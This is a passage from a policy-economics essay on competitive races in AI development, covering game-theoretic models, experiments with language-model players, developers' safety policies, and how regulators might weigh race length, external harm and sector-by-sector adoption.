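The other two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, chose unsafe development in 33% and 22% of the first five rounds. Opus 5 chose it almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk, which matches the theory more closely than people's choices did.

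Pham and colleagues warn against concluding that Gemini models are reckless or that GPT-5.4-nano behaves like a person. GPT-5.4-nano's average resembled the human average, but its play did not resemble human play. When the researchers sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them.

The researchers also doubt that a model understands the game just because it returns a valid choice. They put 685 questions about the game to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and read single-round payoffs perfectly, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and got expected payoffs right only 17% of the time. The seven models may not have been as confused, but these failures mean that sensible-looking moves are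 poor evidence of strategy unless someone has checked that the player understands the race.

The wording of the prompt also had large effects. In tests with Qwen, changing the story around the game while keeping its rules shifted the rate of unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points. Across the models tested with assigned personalities, replacing the most cautious description of a company's executive with the boldest raised the rate by 50 to 98 points. A policy analyst who used such agents to simulate AI companies could get almost any level of safety by rewriting the prompt.

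Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the language models. In the race model, carelessness is harder to avoid when there are more players, but neither language model became steadily less safe as the number of players rose. Pham and colleagues do not treat this as a fair test, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

### What developers have written into their policies

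Participants in these experiments had at most a few pounds at stake. Companies building the most capable AI models have far more at stake, and two of them mention rivals in their published safety policies.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* added such a clause to the company's policy on severe risks. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the European Union's AI Act, keeps that policy in use alongside the new one. But the clause may not have lasted, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face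 breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising the policy in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capability.

Anthropic's policy also refers to rivals, now that the company has dropped its pledge to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to aim for the industry-wide standard only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

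Anthropic's recommendations for the industry can go further than its own plans. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to devise a new biological weapon, it recommends that the industry adopt security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to share what it learns about the threats with policymakers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* describes the February 2026 change more bluntly, saying that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

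These policies resemble the race model's conditionally safe strategy, which does not deter corner-cutting in a race for a large prize. The companies' version is less fragile because each says it will keep some safeguards whatever its rivals do. Both companies also tie their strictest safeguards to dangerous capabilities, so their plans depend on the level of risk, even if competition affects whether they follow those plans.

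Competition may not fully explain Anthropic's change. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also cited the anti-regulatory mood in Washington. In the same week, the Pentagon threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic relaxed its restrictions on military use. The reporters could not establish whether the threat and the change were connected.

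A clause that permits weaker safeguards also does not show that a company has weakened them. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause while careless ones press on, "has not yet arisen". The documents are good evidence that developers expect to react to one another and want room to do so, but they do not show how much pressure from rivals it would take for a developer to weaken its safeguards.

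### Binding a few influential developers

If competitors watch one another closely, a rule for the most prominent of them might improve the conduct of the rest. The network simulations in the previous section support this idea for races in the dilemma zone. Most of the gain came from binding the hubs. Binding moderately connected developers as well added less, and the effect then levelled off. The gain was larger in networks where a developer's rivals also tended to compete with each other, as the leading AI companies do. Giving the bound developers extra money or speed did not make up for binding too few of them.

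The simulated developers copied hubs because hubs earned more. The participants in the experiment could not see what other pairs were earning, and if they copied anything, it was their own rival's last move. Copying of that kind would give a regulator a different reason to regulate the leaders, because a leader that has to be safe cannot lead its rivals to cut corners by doing so itself. But regulating a leader would then affect only the developers racing against it, not those who only hear of its success.

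Amodei describes another way for good conduct to spread, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real". He is not a neutral witness to his own company's influence, but his account fits the simulations in one respect, because he thinks the method works best for whoever is in the lead.

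The simulated hubs kept all their connections however many races they lost, but a real company slowed down by a rule could lose customers and staff to unregulated rivals, and with them the influence that made it worth regulating. If a rule binds only the leaders, the regulator would have to keep checking who they are and extend the rule to any developer that overtakes them.

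## Using the expected length of a race to decide

The dilemma zone runs from a setback risk of 0.33 to one of 0.78 only when the race is short. When Han and colleagues modelled much longer races, careful conduct spread at lower levels of risk, and they based advice for governments on this difference. In The Conversation, they called the short races "AI sprints" and the long ones "AI marathons". They argued that governments should regulate sprints first, because competitors who always ignored safety always won them. They considered regulation less urgent for marathons, where it could keep developers from achieving what they otherwise would. The advice is attractive because the length of a race sounds easier to estimate than the chance of a disaster.

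### What makes a race short

In the model, a race is short if the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than b, the income that developers share each round from products already on sale. It is long if B/W is much smaller than b. Length in this sense is different from calendar time. With a prize of 10,000 and an income of 4 per round, B/W equals b at 2,500 rounds.

Suppose the makers of diagnostic software together earn $20 million a month, and the first to build a system that can replace a radiologist will gain $2.4 billion, or ten years of their combined income. A five-year race for that prize counts as short, because the prize is worth $40 million a month, twice their current income. A race in the same market for $24 million would count as long even if it took only a year, because the prize would be worth $2 million a month.

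The change from one kind of race to the other is gradual. The table applies the paper's formulas to races of different lengths, assuming that precautions reduce the payoff by 1 per round, the speed advantage is 1.5 and unsafe work is never detected.

| Rounds (W) | Prize per round (B/W) | Developers as a group gain from safety above a risk of | Conditionally safe conduct beats unsafe conduct above a risk of |
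|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A race of 2,500 rounds still behaves like a short one, because there is a range of risk in which developers would gain from safety but end up neglecting it. The boundaries of that range cross at about 9,100 rounds, when the prize is worth roughly a quarter as much per round as current sales. In longer races, developers can instead end up more careful than is good for their income.

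### Why the paper recommends risk-taking in some marathons

In a very long race the prize hardly counts. Two safe developers split an income of 4 and pay 1 each for precautions, so each earns 1 per round. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each but keep it only with probability 1 − p_r. Safety is better for the group when

1 > 2(1 − p_r), which means p_r > 0.5.

A conditionally safe developer also earns 1 against its own kind. Against an unsafe rival it loses a little in the first round, then copies the rival and earns 2. An unsafe developer earns 2(1 − p_r) against either. By the test for risk dominance, conditional safety beats unsafe conduct when

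1 + 2 > 2(1 − p_r) + 2(1 − p_r), which means p_r > 0.25.

Falling behind in the first round costs a conditionally safe developer the whole prize in a sprint, but only part of one round's income in a marathon. (A developer that stays safe whatever its rival does is less successful, and beats unsafe conduct only above a risk of about 0.64.)

When the risk is between 0.25 and 0.5, conditionally safe conduct tends to spread, although developers would earn more if they all skipped precautions. With a risk of 0.4, they would each earn 1.2 by being unsafe and 1 by being safe. Han and colleagues call this range a dilemma zone too, but they conclude that policy here should encourage risk-taking, because developers take too few risks.

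That conclusion depends heavily on how much safety costs. In general, the group gains from precautions when the risk exceeds 2c/b, and conditional safety prevails when it exceeds c/b. In the paper, precautions cost half of a firm's product income. If they cost a tenth of it instead, the range of risks in which Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10.

In a very long race, the unsafe pair's extra income is the money it did not spend on precautions, rather than a return on faster innovation. Customers spend the same amount however quickly developers work, and two equally fast developers split it evenly. The unsafe pair also reaches the goal sooner, but the model gives this almost no value once the prize is small compared with sales. In these formulas, the cost of safety work is therefore almost the only support for the warning in The Conversation about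 marathons that fail to reach their potential.

A more serious problem with the lower boundary of 0.25 is that the payoff formula leaves out a risk. A conditionally safe developer with an unsafe rival skips precautions in every round but the first, yet the formula gives it the full 2 per round, with no chance of a setback. If it ran the same risk as its rival, it would earn 2(1 − p_r), and the boundary would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. The group also starts to gain from safety at 0.5, so the zone in which developers are too careful would disappear. Han and colleagues reach the same boundary in a variant where one developer's disaster also wipes out its rival's gains.

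The advice to encourage risk-taking in marathons is therefore weak. The milder claim that marathons need less enforcement still holds after the correction, because developers who copy one another would then tend towards whichever behaviour earned the group more.

### How detection changes a long race

Losing a round's income through exposure matters far more in a marathon than in a sprint, because in a marathon that income is nearly all a developer earns. Suppose each unsafe developer has a 50% chance of exposure in every round. If only one of a pair is exposed, the other sells to all the customers, so the pair loses the market only when both are exposed, which happens a quarter of the time. Each developer therefore expects to earn 1.5 per round instead of 2, before allowing for setbacks. The risk above which the group gains from safety falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and by the paper's formula the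 risk above which conditional safety prevails falls from 0.25 to 0.17.

In a long race with a risk of 0.2, developers skip precautions and earn 1.6 each if there is no chance of detection. If the chance of detection is 50%, conditional safety becomes the dominant strategy and they earn 1 each. Han and colleagues therefore suggest less monitoring in long races where the risk is low to intermediate. Where the risk is high, they found that a moderate amount of monitoring gave the highest income.

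Their measure counts an exposed product as lost income but omits the harm it might have done to customers, so it understates the value of monitoring. The result is more useful for choosing a penalty, because taking away current sales can change how developers behave in a marathon without threatening the prize.

### How the slogan differs from the paper

For short races, Han and colleagues call for regulation only inside the dilemma zone, so their paper does not support regulating every short race.

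A regulator might be able to tell sprints from marathons but know nothing about their risks. If sprints are equally common at every level of risk and the speed advantage is 1.5, enforcing safety in all of them yields less than half the gain of enforcing it only in the dilemma zone, because losses in low-risk sprints cancel the rest. If most sprints are low-risk, the policy does more harm than good by the model's measure.

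In the model, an unsafe developer is faster than a careful one, so it finishes first in a race of any length. Careful developers do better in marathons only because finishing first matters less there. A long race therefore gives a regulator no reason to worry less about what the first finisher will release.

With the paper's numbers, the length of a race matters less than the slogan suggests. When the risk is above about 0.5, developers as a group gain from safety in both short and long races, and when it is below about 0.33, they lose from it in both. Length changes which outcome is best for them only between those two levels, but it also affects whether they need a rule to reach that outcome.

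### Whether anyone can forecast the length

A regulator may not know how long a race will last. Han and colleagues reply that it only needs to know whether the end is near or far, not the exact date. This is a fair answer when the prize is a hundred times current income or a hundredth of it. But the regulator also has to estimate the prize and future sales, and an estimate of the time remaining can quickly go out of date, as the events of 2026 show.

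OpenAI has published its models' "loss" after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Loss measures how well a model predicts text it was not trained on, and a lower loss means better predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to 13 of these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the trend changed in February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

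OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* links groundbreaking results in mathematics to a loss of about 0.76 and predicts further major abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier pace and under five months at the later one. A regulator who used the earlier pace to classify a race at the start of the year could have been wrong by the end of the year.

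The faster pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, which would mean that the steep line shows delayed progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement, and doubts this but notes that the held-out data set is small. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to AI doing the research. gw's explanation, if correct, does not strengthen the case for relying on forecasts, because a regulator extrapolating from the slow years would still have missed the jump.

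80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR found a speed-up at Anthropic as well. After 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

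The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team did not foresee the substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Thezvi was less surprised because he had already revised his expectations. The acceleration was therefore at least partly foreseeable, but a regulator would have had to know which forecaster to believe.

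Mathematics provides a simple example of a race that ended sooner than expected. 80,000 Hours describes a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years until AI helped to settle it in 2026. The problem's long history gave no hint that a solution was close. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year before one model began to solve important ones in quick succession. A regulator watching those attempts would have seen little sign of progress until developers had almost reached the goal.

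Forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares predictions with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than predicted by the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid progress. Thezvi, however, estimates that the speed-up of research at Anthropic is several months ahead of the same scenario. One forecast can be too slow for laboratory research and too fast for office work, so a regulator would have to decide which of these the race in question resembles.

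Nobody can measure the present pace of AI development well. METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, which left little evidence for setting an upper limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, describe the same difficulty in November. Epoch AI, a research group, looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found none in one of them, a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Whether a race appears to have sped up can therefore depend on the test used.

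### Races that shrink, and races that feed others

A sudden acceleration in progress can make a long race short. For example, a race for a prize worth two years of the market's current income might be expected to last ten years. Spread over that time, the prize is worth a fifth of the market's current monthly income per month, so the race counts as long. If progress then becomes seven times as fast, the race lasts about 17 months and the prize is worth 1.4 times current monthly income per month. Developers now have a strong reason to cut corners, and the regulator, which had given the race low priority, has little time to write rules.

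Regular reviews would help if the regulator could act between them. Another option is to treat doubtful cases as sprints when the risk looks intermediate. With a risk of 0.4, each developer loses about 5 units of income per round if a 100-round race is left alone, compared with 0.2 if safety is enforced in a very long race. The regulator could also relax an unnecessary rule later in a marathon, whereas a sprint may end before the regulator can correct a failure to act. This argument does not help with low-risk races, where enforcement reduces developers' income far more in a sprint than in a marathon.

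A long race to build a broadly capable system could also include short races to build its parts, so a regulator who did not regulate the long race might leave the short ones unregulated too.

A better general-purpose model can also speed up work in every field that uses it. OpenAI reports that its models gained major new abilities in both cybersecurity and mathematics once their loss fell below 0.8. An advance in pretraining can thus shorten many races in the same month, and a regulator that had estimated each race's length separately could find most of its estimates wrong at once. The regulator could instead classify a shared model by the shortest race it contributes to, but a model with thousands of uses would then almost always count as part of a short race.

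### The race to build general-purpose models

The contest between the leading AI companies has features of both a marathon and a sprint. The companies already earn large sums from subscriptions and from businesses that build on their models, which is typical of a marathon, but they also expect the kind of enormous prize typical of a sprint.

If the prize and the sales are worth about the same per round, the row for 2,500 rounds in the table is the closest match. In that row, developers gain from safety when the risk is above 0.40, but they need a rule to make them act safely until the risk reaches 0.62. High current income narrows this dilemma zone without removing it. Taking sales away from developers exposed as unsafe would not narrow it much further. Even if they had a 50% chance of being exposed and losing each round's income, unsafe conduct would keep its advantage up to a risk of about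 0.59.

Whether the two are equal depends on what the winner gains. If the lead changes hands every few months and brings no lasting advantage, the prize is small and the companies are competing mainly for customers. But if AI can take over the research that improves it, the first company to reach that point might gain a permanent lead. OpenAI thinks a burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. A company that believes this sees a huge prize and few rounds left, so it has the incentives of a company in a short race, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. A company that shares Naam's view of how slowly AI masters messy real work has more reason to look after its existing customers. Both may be competing in the same market, so a regulator could not assign the race a single length without taking a side in their disagreement.

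## Harm that falls on people outside the race

The race model measures social welfare only by developers' average payoff, so risk-taking counts as beneficial when it benefits developers. Han and colleagues write that AI should also benefit "interested users in society", but customers appear in the model only as a source of income. Patients, job applicants and civilians have no payoff in the model, so an injury to one of them lowers measured welfare only if it also ruins the developer.

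### Sharing a disaster among the competitors

Han and colleagues acknowledge that a disaster could affect society as a whole, and they examine shared risk in an appendix. There, an unsafe developer's disaster also destroys a fraction of its safe rival's gains. In short races, the boundaries of the dilemma zone stay at 0.33 and 0.78 whatever that fraction is. In the abstract, they describe their results as robust to collective setbacks, by which they mean setbacks shared by the competitors.

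The boundaries stay the same because the disaster hits a developer with little left to lose. A safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it can lose only its small product income. Two unsafe developers do have a prize to lose, but in the appendix neither is harmed by the other's disaster. If either one's disaster ruined both, and the two risks were independent, an unsafe pair would keep its gains with probability (1 − p_r)², and the lower boundary would fall from 0.33 to 0.18.

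Han and colleagues find in their appendix that sharing the damage makes unsafe conduct more common in very long races. They treat this as a gain in welfare that reduces the need for regulation, because they think developers in such races tend to be too careful. Their measure of welfare is a poor guide to what the public should want, because it can improve when a disaster spreads to more victims.

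### Counting the outsiders

A small change to the model brings outsiders in. The calculation that follows is an illustration and not a published result. Suppose that each setback costs outsiders h times the winnings that the developer loses. In a short race, two careful developers earn 1 each per round. Two careless ones would earn s each if nothing went wrong, but with probability p_r a careless developer loses its s and outsiders lose hs. Society as a whole then prefers safety when

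1 > s(1 − p_r) − h s p_r, which means p_r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h).

With a speed advantage of 1.5 and h equal to 9, the lower boundary falls from 0.33 to 0.03. The upper boundary stays at 0.78 because developers bear none of the extra harm and so behave as before. The table shows the effect on 100 short races spread evenly over all levels of risk. It omits the 22 races above 0.78, where developers in the model are careful without a rule.

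| Harm to outsiders per unit of winnings lost (h) | Society gains from safety above a risk of | Races to leave alone | Races that need a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 33 | 44 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 17 | 61 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 3 | 74 |
| 99 | 0.003 | Fewer than 1 | 77 |

Real races may cluster at low levels of risk, where the change is larger. If all 100 races had risks between zero and 10%, none would need a rule by the developers' measure, but about 67 would with h equal to 9.

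External harm can also make a blanket rule better than a targeted one. In the earlier example of three races with risks of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, enforcing safety only in the middle race gave a total of 3.35, against 3 for a blanket rule. When h is 9, careless developers in the low-risk race still earn 1.35, but they also do 1.35 of harm to outsiders, so the race adds nothing to the total. The targeted rule now yields 2, while the blanket rule still yields 3. A regulator who targeted both of the first two races would match the blanket rule's total but could not exceed it.

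Exempting the riskiest race was already doubtful given how people behaved in the experiment, and it becomes a worse gamble too. If developers were careless at a risk of 0.9, the race would be worth −12 instead of 1. If a rule proved unnecessary, only the effort of enforcing it would be wasted.

Even this version understates some harms, because it assumes outsiders lose only when the developer does. A tool that hides job adverts from women may sell well for years, leaving its developer with almost no risk of a setback. Suppose the careless version of such a product does outsiders harm worth more than a third of what its developer earns, and the careful version does them none. If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, society would prefer precautions even with no chance of a setback, so a low setback risk is weak evidence that a race is harmless.

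### Benefits that developers do not capture

Someone who favors regulating fewer races can reply that outsiders also gain from AI. A hospital pays for a diagnostic system, but a patient whose cancer it finds in time may gain far more than the hospital paid. A regulator who counts the harm to outsiders should also count this benefit.

Suppose a system that reads scans would earn its developer $100 million and be worth a further $400 million to patients. A careful team needs 12 months to build it and a careless team needs eight. The careless team runs a 5% risk that its system will miss tumours and hospitals will abandon it. In that case, the developer's earnings and the benefit to patients would both be lost, and patients would suffer $900 million of harm. The figures in the table are expected values divided by the time taken, as in the race model.

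| What the regulator counts | Careful team, per year | Careless team, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's winnings | $100 million | $142.5 million |
| Winnings and harm to patients | $100 million | $75 million |
| Winnings, harm and benefit to patients | $500 million | $645 million |

The regulator would regulate this race on the second count but not on the first or third. If outsiders' benefits are g times the developer's winnings, the boundary is (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h/(1 + g)), which is 0.12 here, compared with 0.03 when the benefits are left out. Larger benefits move the boundary back towards 0.33, but it cannot exceed 0.33 unless outsiders gain proportionally more from speed than developers do.

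The reply depends on measuring value per year of development, which suits developers better than patients. Patients only get the system four months sooner. If hospitals will use it until a replacement arrives ten years after the careful team's launch date, the earlier launch adds about 3% to its total use. The 5% risk of losing the system outweighs that gain, even without counting missed tumours. The answer would be different for a system that helps contain an epidemic, because four months might cover most of the outbreak.

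Adding gains and harms together also lets one person's gain cancel another's injury. This is easier to defend when the same patients could either benefit or be harmed than when the people at risk may gain nothing, as with a weapon.

### When one disaster ruins every competitor

Economists have recently studied races in which a disaster destroys all the firms, however careful each has been. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm at full speed. If the leading firm goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle, a disaster can end both firms' profits for good, and the risk may grow the further ahead it gets. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

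When the hazard is low, permanent pacing can't last, because either firm would gain by racing ahead instead of advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. When the hazard is high, endless racing can't last, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. At hazards in between, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

When the hazard beyond the safe limit is constant, it counts as "low" if it is smaller than the extra profit growth that two level firms get by racing instead of pacing. If racing adds 10 percentage points a year to their growth, pacing cannot last unless the chance of disaster is at least roughly 10% a year, which few members of the public would call low. Fudenberg and Koh note that a disaster in their model only ends the firms' profits, and that firms which also cared about social losses would pace more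 readily.

One of the paper's examples lies in the intermediate range. By the paper's formulas, two evenly matched firms would each earn about 16% more by pacing together than by racing. But if a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival races throughout, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, so neither firm wants to slow down alone. A rule could help by assuring each firm that the other will slow down, and once both were pacing, neither would gain by breaking away. The rule would have to come early, because if capability is already far ahead of safety knowledge, the leader would lose so much by waiting that it would keep racing.

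Secrecy makes pacing harder. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Pacing can survive any delay at high hazards, only a sufficiently short delay at intermediate hazards, and no delay, however short, at low hazards. With the values from the same example and a constant hazard, lowering the hazard by a third cuts the longest delay pacing can survive to about a seventh of its previous length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay. A regulator who wants to rely on mutual restraint would therefore need to know what the firms can see of each other's work, as well as how dangerous that work is.

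Firms may also enter a race that is bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-level abilities. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. This can be rational if a firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's disaster. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of disaster once it arrives depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Giving every firm more money for safety work could therefore help in one market and do harm in another.

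Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result gives a reason not to assume that a race belongs in the innovation zone just because developers choose to hurry. Developers may compete eagerly in a race that isn't worth running, even for them.

### Why firms move too fast

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much each incentive contributes to the rush to develop AI. It models three laboratories while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe caused by any one laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain. The numbers describe a scenario that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

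The racing laboratories finish in 18 months. If they all faced the same limit on the share of computing power spent on making models more capable, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. The paper sets this limit at the level that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff.

The difference comes from how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard to be worthwhile. Under the common limit, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for receiving the money later. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 still make up for receiving the money later, and another 0.5 arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard its own research creates. The remaining 7.5 arise because a month's head start improves a laboratory's chance of taking the prize from its rivals.

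The two distortions reinforce each other, so the contest is a smaller part of the problem than these figures suggest. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If the contest remained but each laboratory counted all the hazard its research created for the three of them, the chance would fall to 33%. Averaged over the two orders in which the distortions could be removed, the contest explains 65% of the gap between racing and the common limit. That share drops to 44% when the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. The paper also sets the strength of the contest so that laboratories spend half their computing power on research, which builds part of the result into the assumptions.

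The model is more useful for comparing rules. If one laboratory alone slowed to the common limit, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. A rule that bound only one leading developer would achieve about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. If all three had to raise safety work from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the chance would be 54%. Even with full compliance, this requirement would lose part of its effect because the laboratories would respond by racing faster. With the same share for safety work and a common limit on research, the chance would be 4%.

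The 6% that remains under the common limit is the level that suits the laboratories. The calculation excludes benefits to customers and losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes. People who would suffer in a catastrophe without sharing in the prize might want a stricter limit, and people waiting for a useful product might want a looser one.

### What a regulator has to know about the harm

To justify leaving a race alone, the regulator needs more than an estimate of the setback risk. It also needs to know how much a setback would harm outsiders compared with the developer's winnings, and whether the product could hurt people while continuing to sell. It must weigh these harms against how much outsiders would gain and how much of that gain they would lose by waiting. If one developer's disaster could ruin the other developers, their willingness to race is not evidence that the race is worth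 it.

Rough estimates of the harm to outsiders are sometimes enough. If a failed product would harm outsiders a tenth as much as its developer, the boundary is still about 0.30. If it would harm them a thousand times as much, with no comparable benefit, almost any risk is too high. The difficult cases lie between these extremes, where the regulator has to show that a risk is small.

Showing that the risk is below the boundary takes far more evidence when the regulator counts harm to outsiders. Suppose the regulator wants 95% confidence and has only the record of similar careless projects. It would need eight projects without a setback for a boundary of 0.33, but about 90 for a boundary of 0.03. A new technology is unlikely to have that many predecessors.

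## One rule for every sector, or a different rule for each

A regulator with too few precedents to judge a new technology can allow it in some sectors and hold it back in others while evidence builds up. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) worked out which sectors should adopt the technology first and found that one rule for all sectors often can't produce that order. Their model covers the firms that adopt AI rather than the developers who race to build it, so it leaves out the pressure to skip precautions. It does include external harm, since each firm may bear only part of the damage it causes.

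### When a sector should switch

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may have seriously harmful uses, and nobody knows at the start whether it does. They call the discovery of such uses a disaster. From then on, any sector still using the technology does damage every year, in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some sectors can go back to the old technology, but others can't. Their example is schools, which might be unable to stop students from using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

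The probability that harmful uses exist falls with every year in which none appear. In the paper's main example, it starts at 20%, and any harmful uses would take an average of 20 years to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

A sector should switch once

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output the sector would gain this year from the new technology. The sector produces Q_O with the old technology and αQ_N with the new one, where α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. The current probability that harmful uses exist is μ, the yearly rate at which they would become known is λ, and the chance that the sector could not return to the old technology is η. The bracket is the loss from being unable to return,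 which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which future damage exceeds the output of the new one. Yearly damage is δ times Q_N, the discount rate is ρ, and the two technologies grow at rates g_O and g_N. The condition holds when damage is at least as large as the new technology's output, so that any sector able to return to the old technology would do so.

Suppose a sector produces $100 million a year with either technology, and a disaster would make the new one do $200 million of damage a year. With the paper's numbers and the slower of its two growth rates, the chance of getting stuck in the coming year is 0.5%, and being stuck would cost about $12 billion in today's money. The expected loss is therefore about $61 million a year, with no gain in output yet, so the sector should wait. After about 29 years without a disaster, the new technology produces 19% more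 than the old one, and the expected loss has fallen to the value of that extra output.

### How long the wait could be

In their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%, based on a McKinsey forecast. They use a discount rate of 4%. Their 20% starting probability is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They also assume that damage would range from one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, but they cite no data for either assumption.

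Full adoption then takes about 40 years at the slower growth rate and almost 60 at the faster one. The working paper, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), has the same inputs and results as the journal version. The table applies the paper's formula to the years in between.

| Years without a disaster | Sectors that should have switched, slower growth | Sectors that should have switched, faster growth |
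|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. First, damage grows with capability, so a sector that cannot abandon a fast-improving technology does ever more harm. Second, when output grows almost as fast as the discount rate, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it.

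The first reason assumes that yearly damage grows as the technology becomes more capable. In their *Online Appendix*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also try a version in which yearly damage stays fixed. Adoption is then much faster, and faster growth speeds it up. They argue that many of AI's suspected dangers grow with capability, which is plausible for cyberattacks or disinformation. It is less obvious for a tool that sorts job applications, because a modest system can already discriminate against everyone who applies.

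The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, which may make waiting look more useful than it is. At the slower growth rate, no sector should switch for the first 18 years, yet the probability of harmful uses still falls from 20% to 9% over that time. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that early use might teach more and leave the question to future work. If harmful uses are discovered only through use, a general delay postpones the evidence as well as the harm. A regulator would then want a few sectors to start early, preferably ones that could switch back.

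### Why a uniform tax can fail

Firms left to themselves follow the same condition as society, except that they count only the damage they would bear. A sector therefore switches too early whenever its private damage is smaller than the damage to society as a whole. To correct this, the regulator can tax use of the new technology before any disaster. The ideal tax for a sector is

μλη(δ − γ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N),

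where γ is private damage, measured like δ as a multiple of Q_N. The tax equals the expected damage that the firm would otherwise ignore. It is larger where adoption is harder to undo and where the gap between social and private damage is wider.

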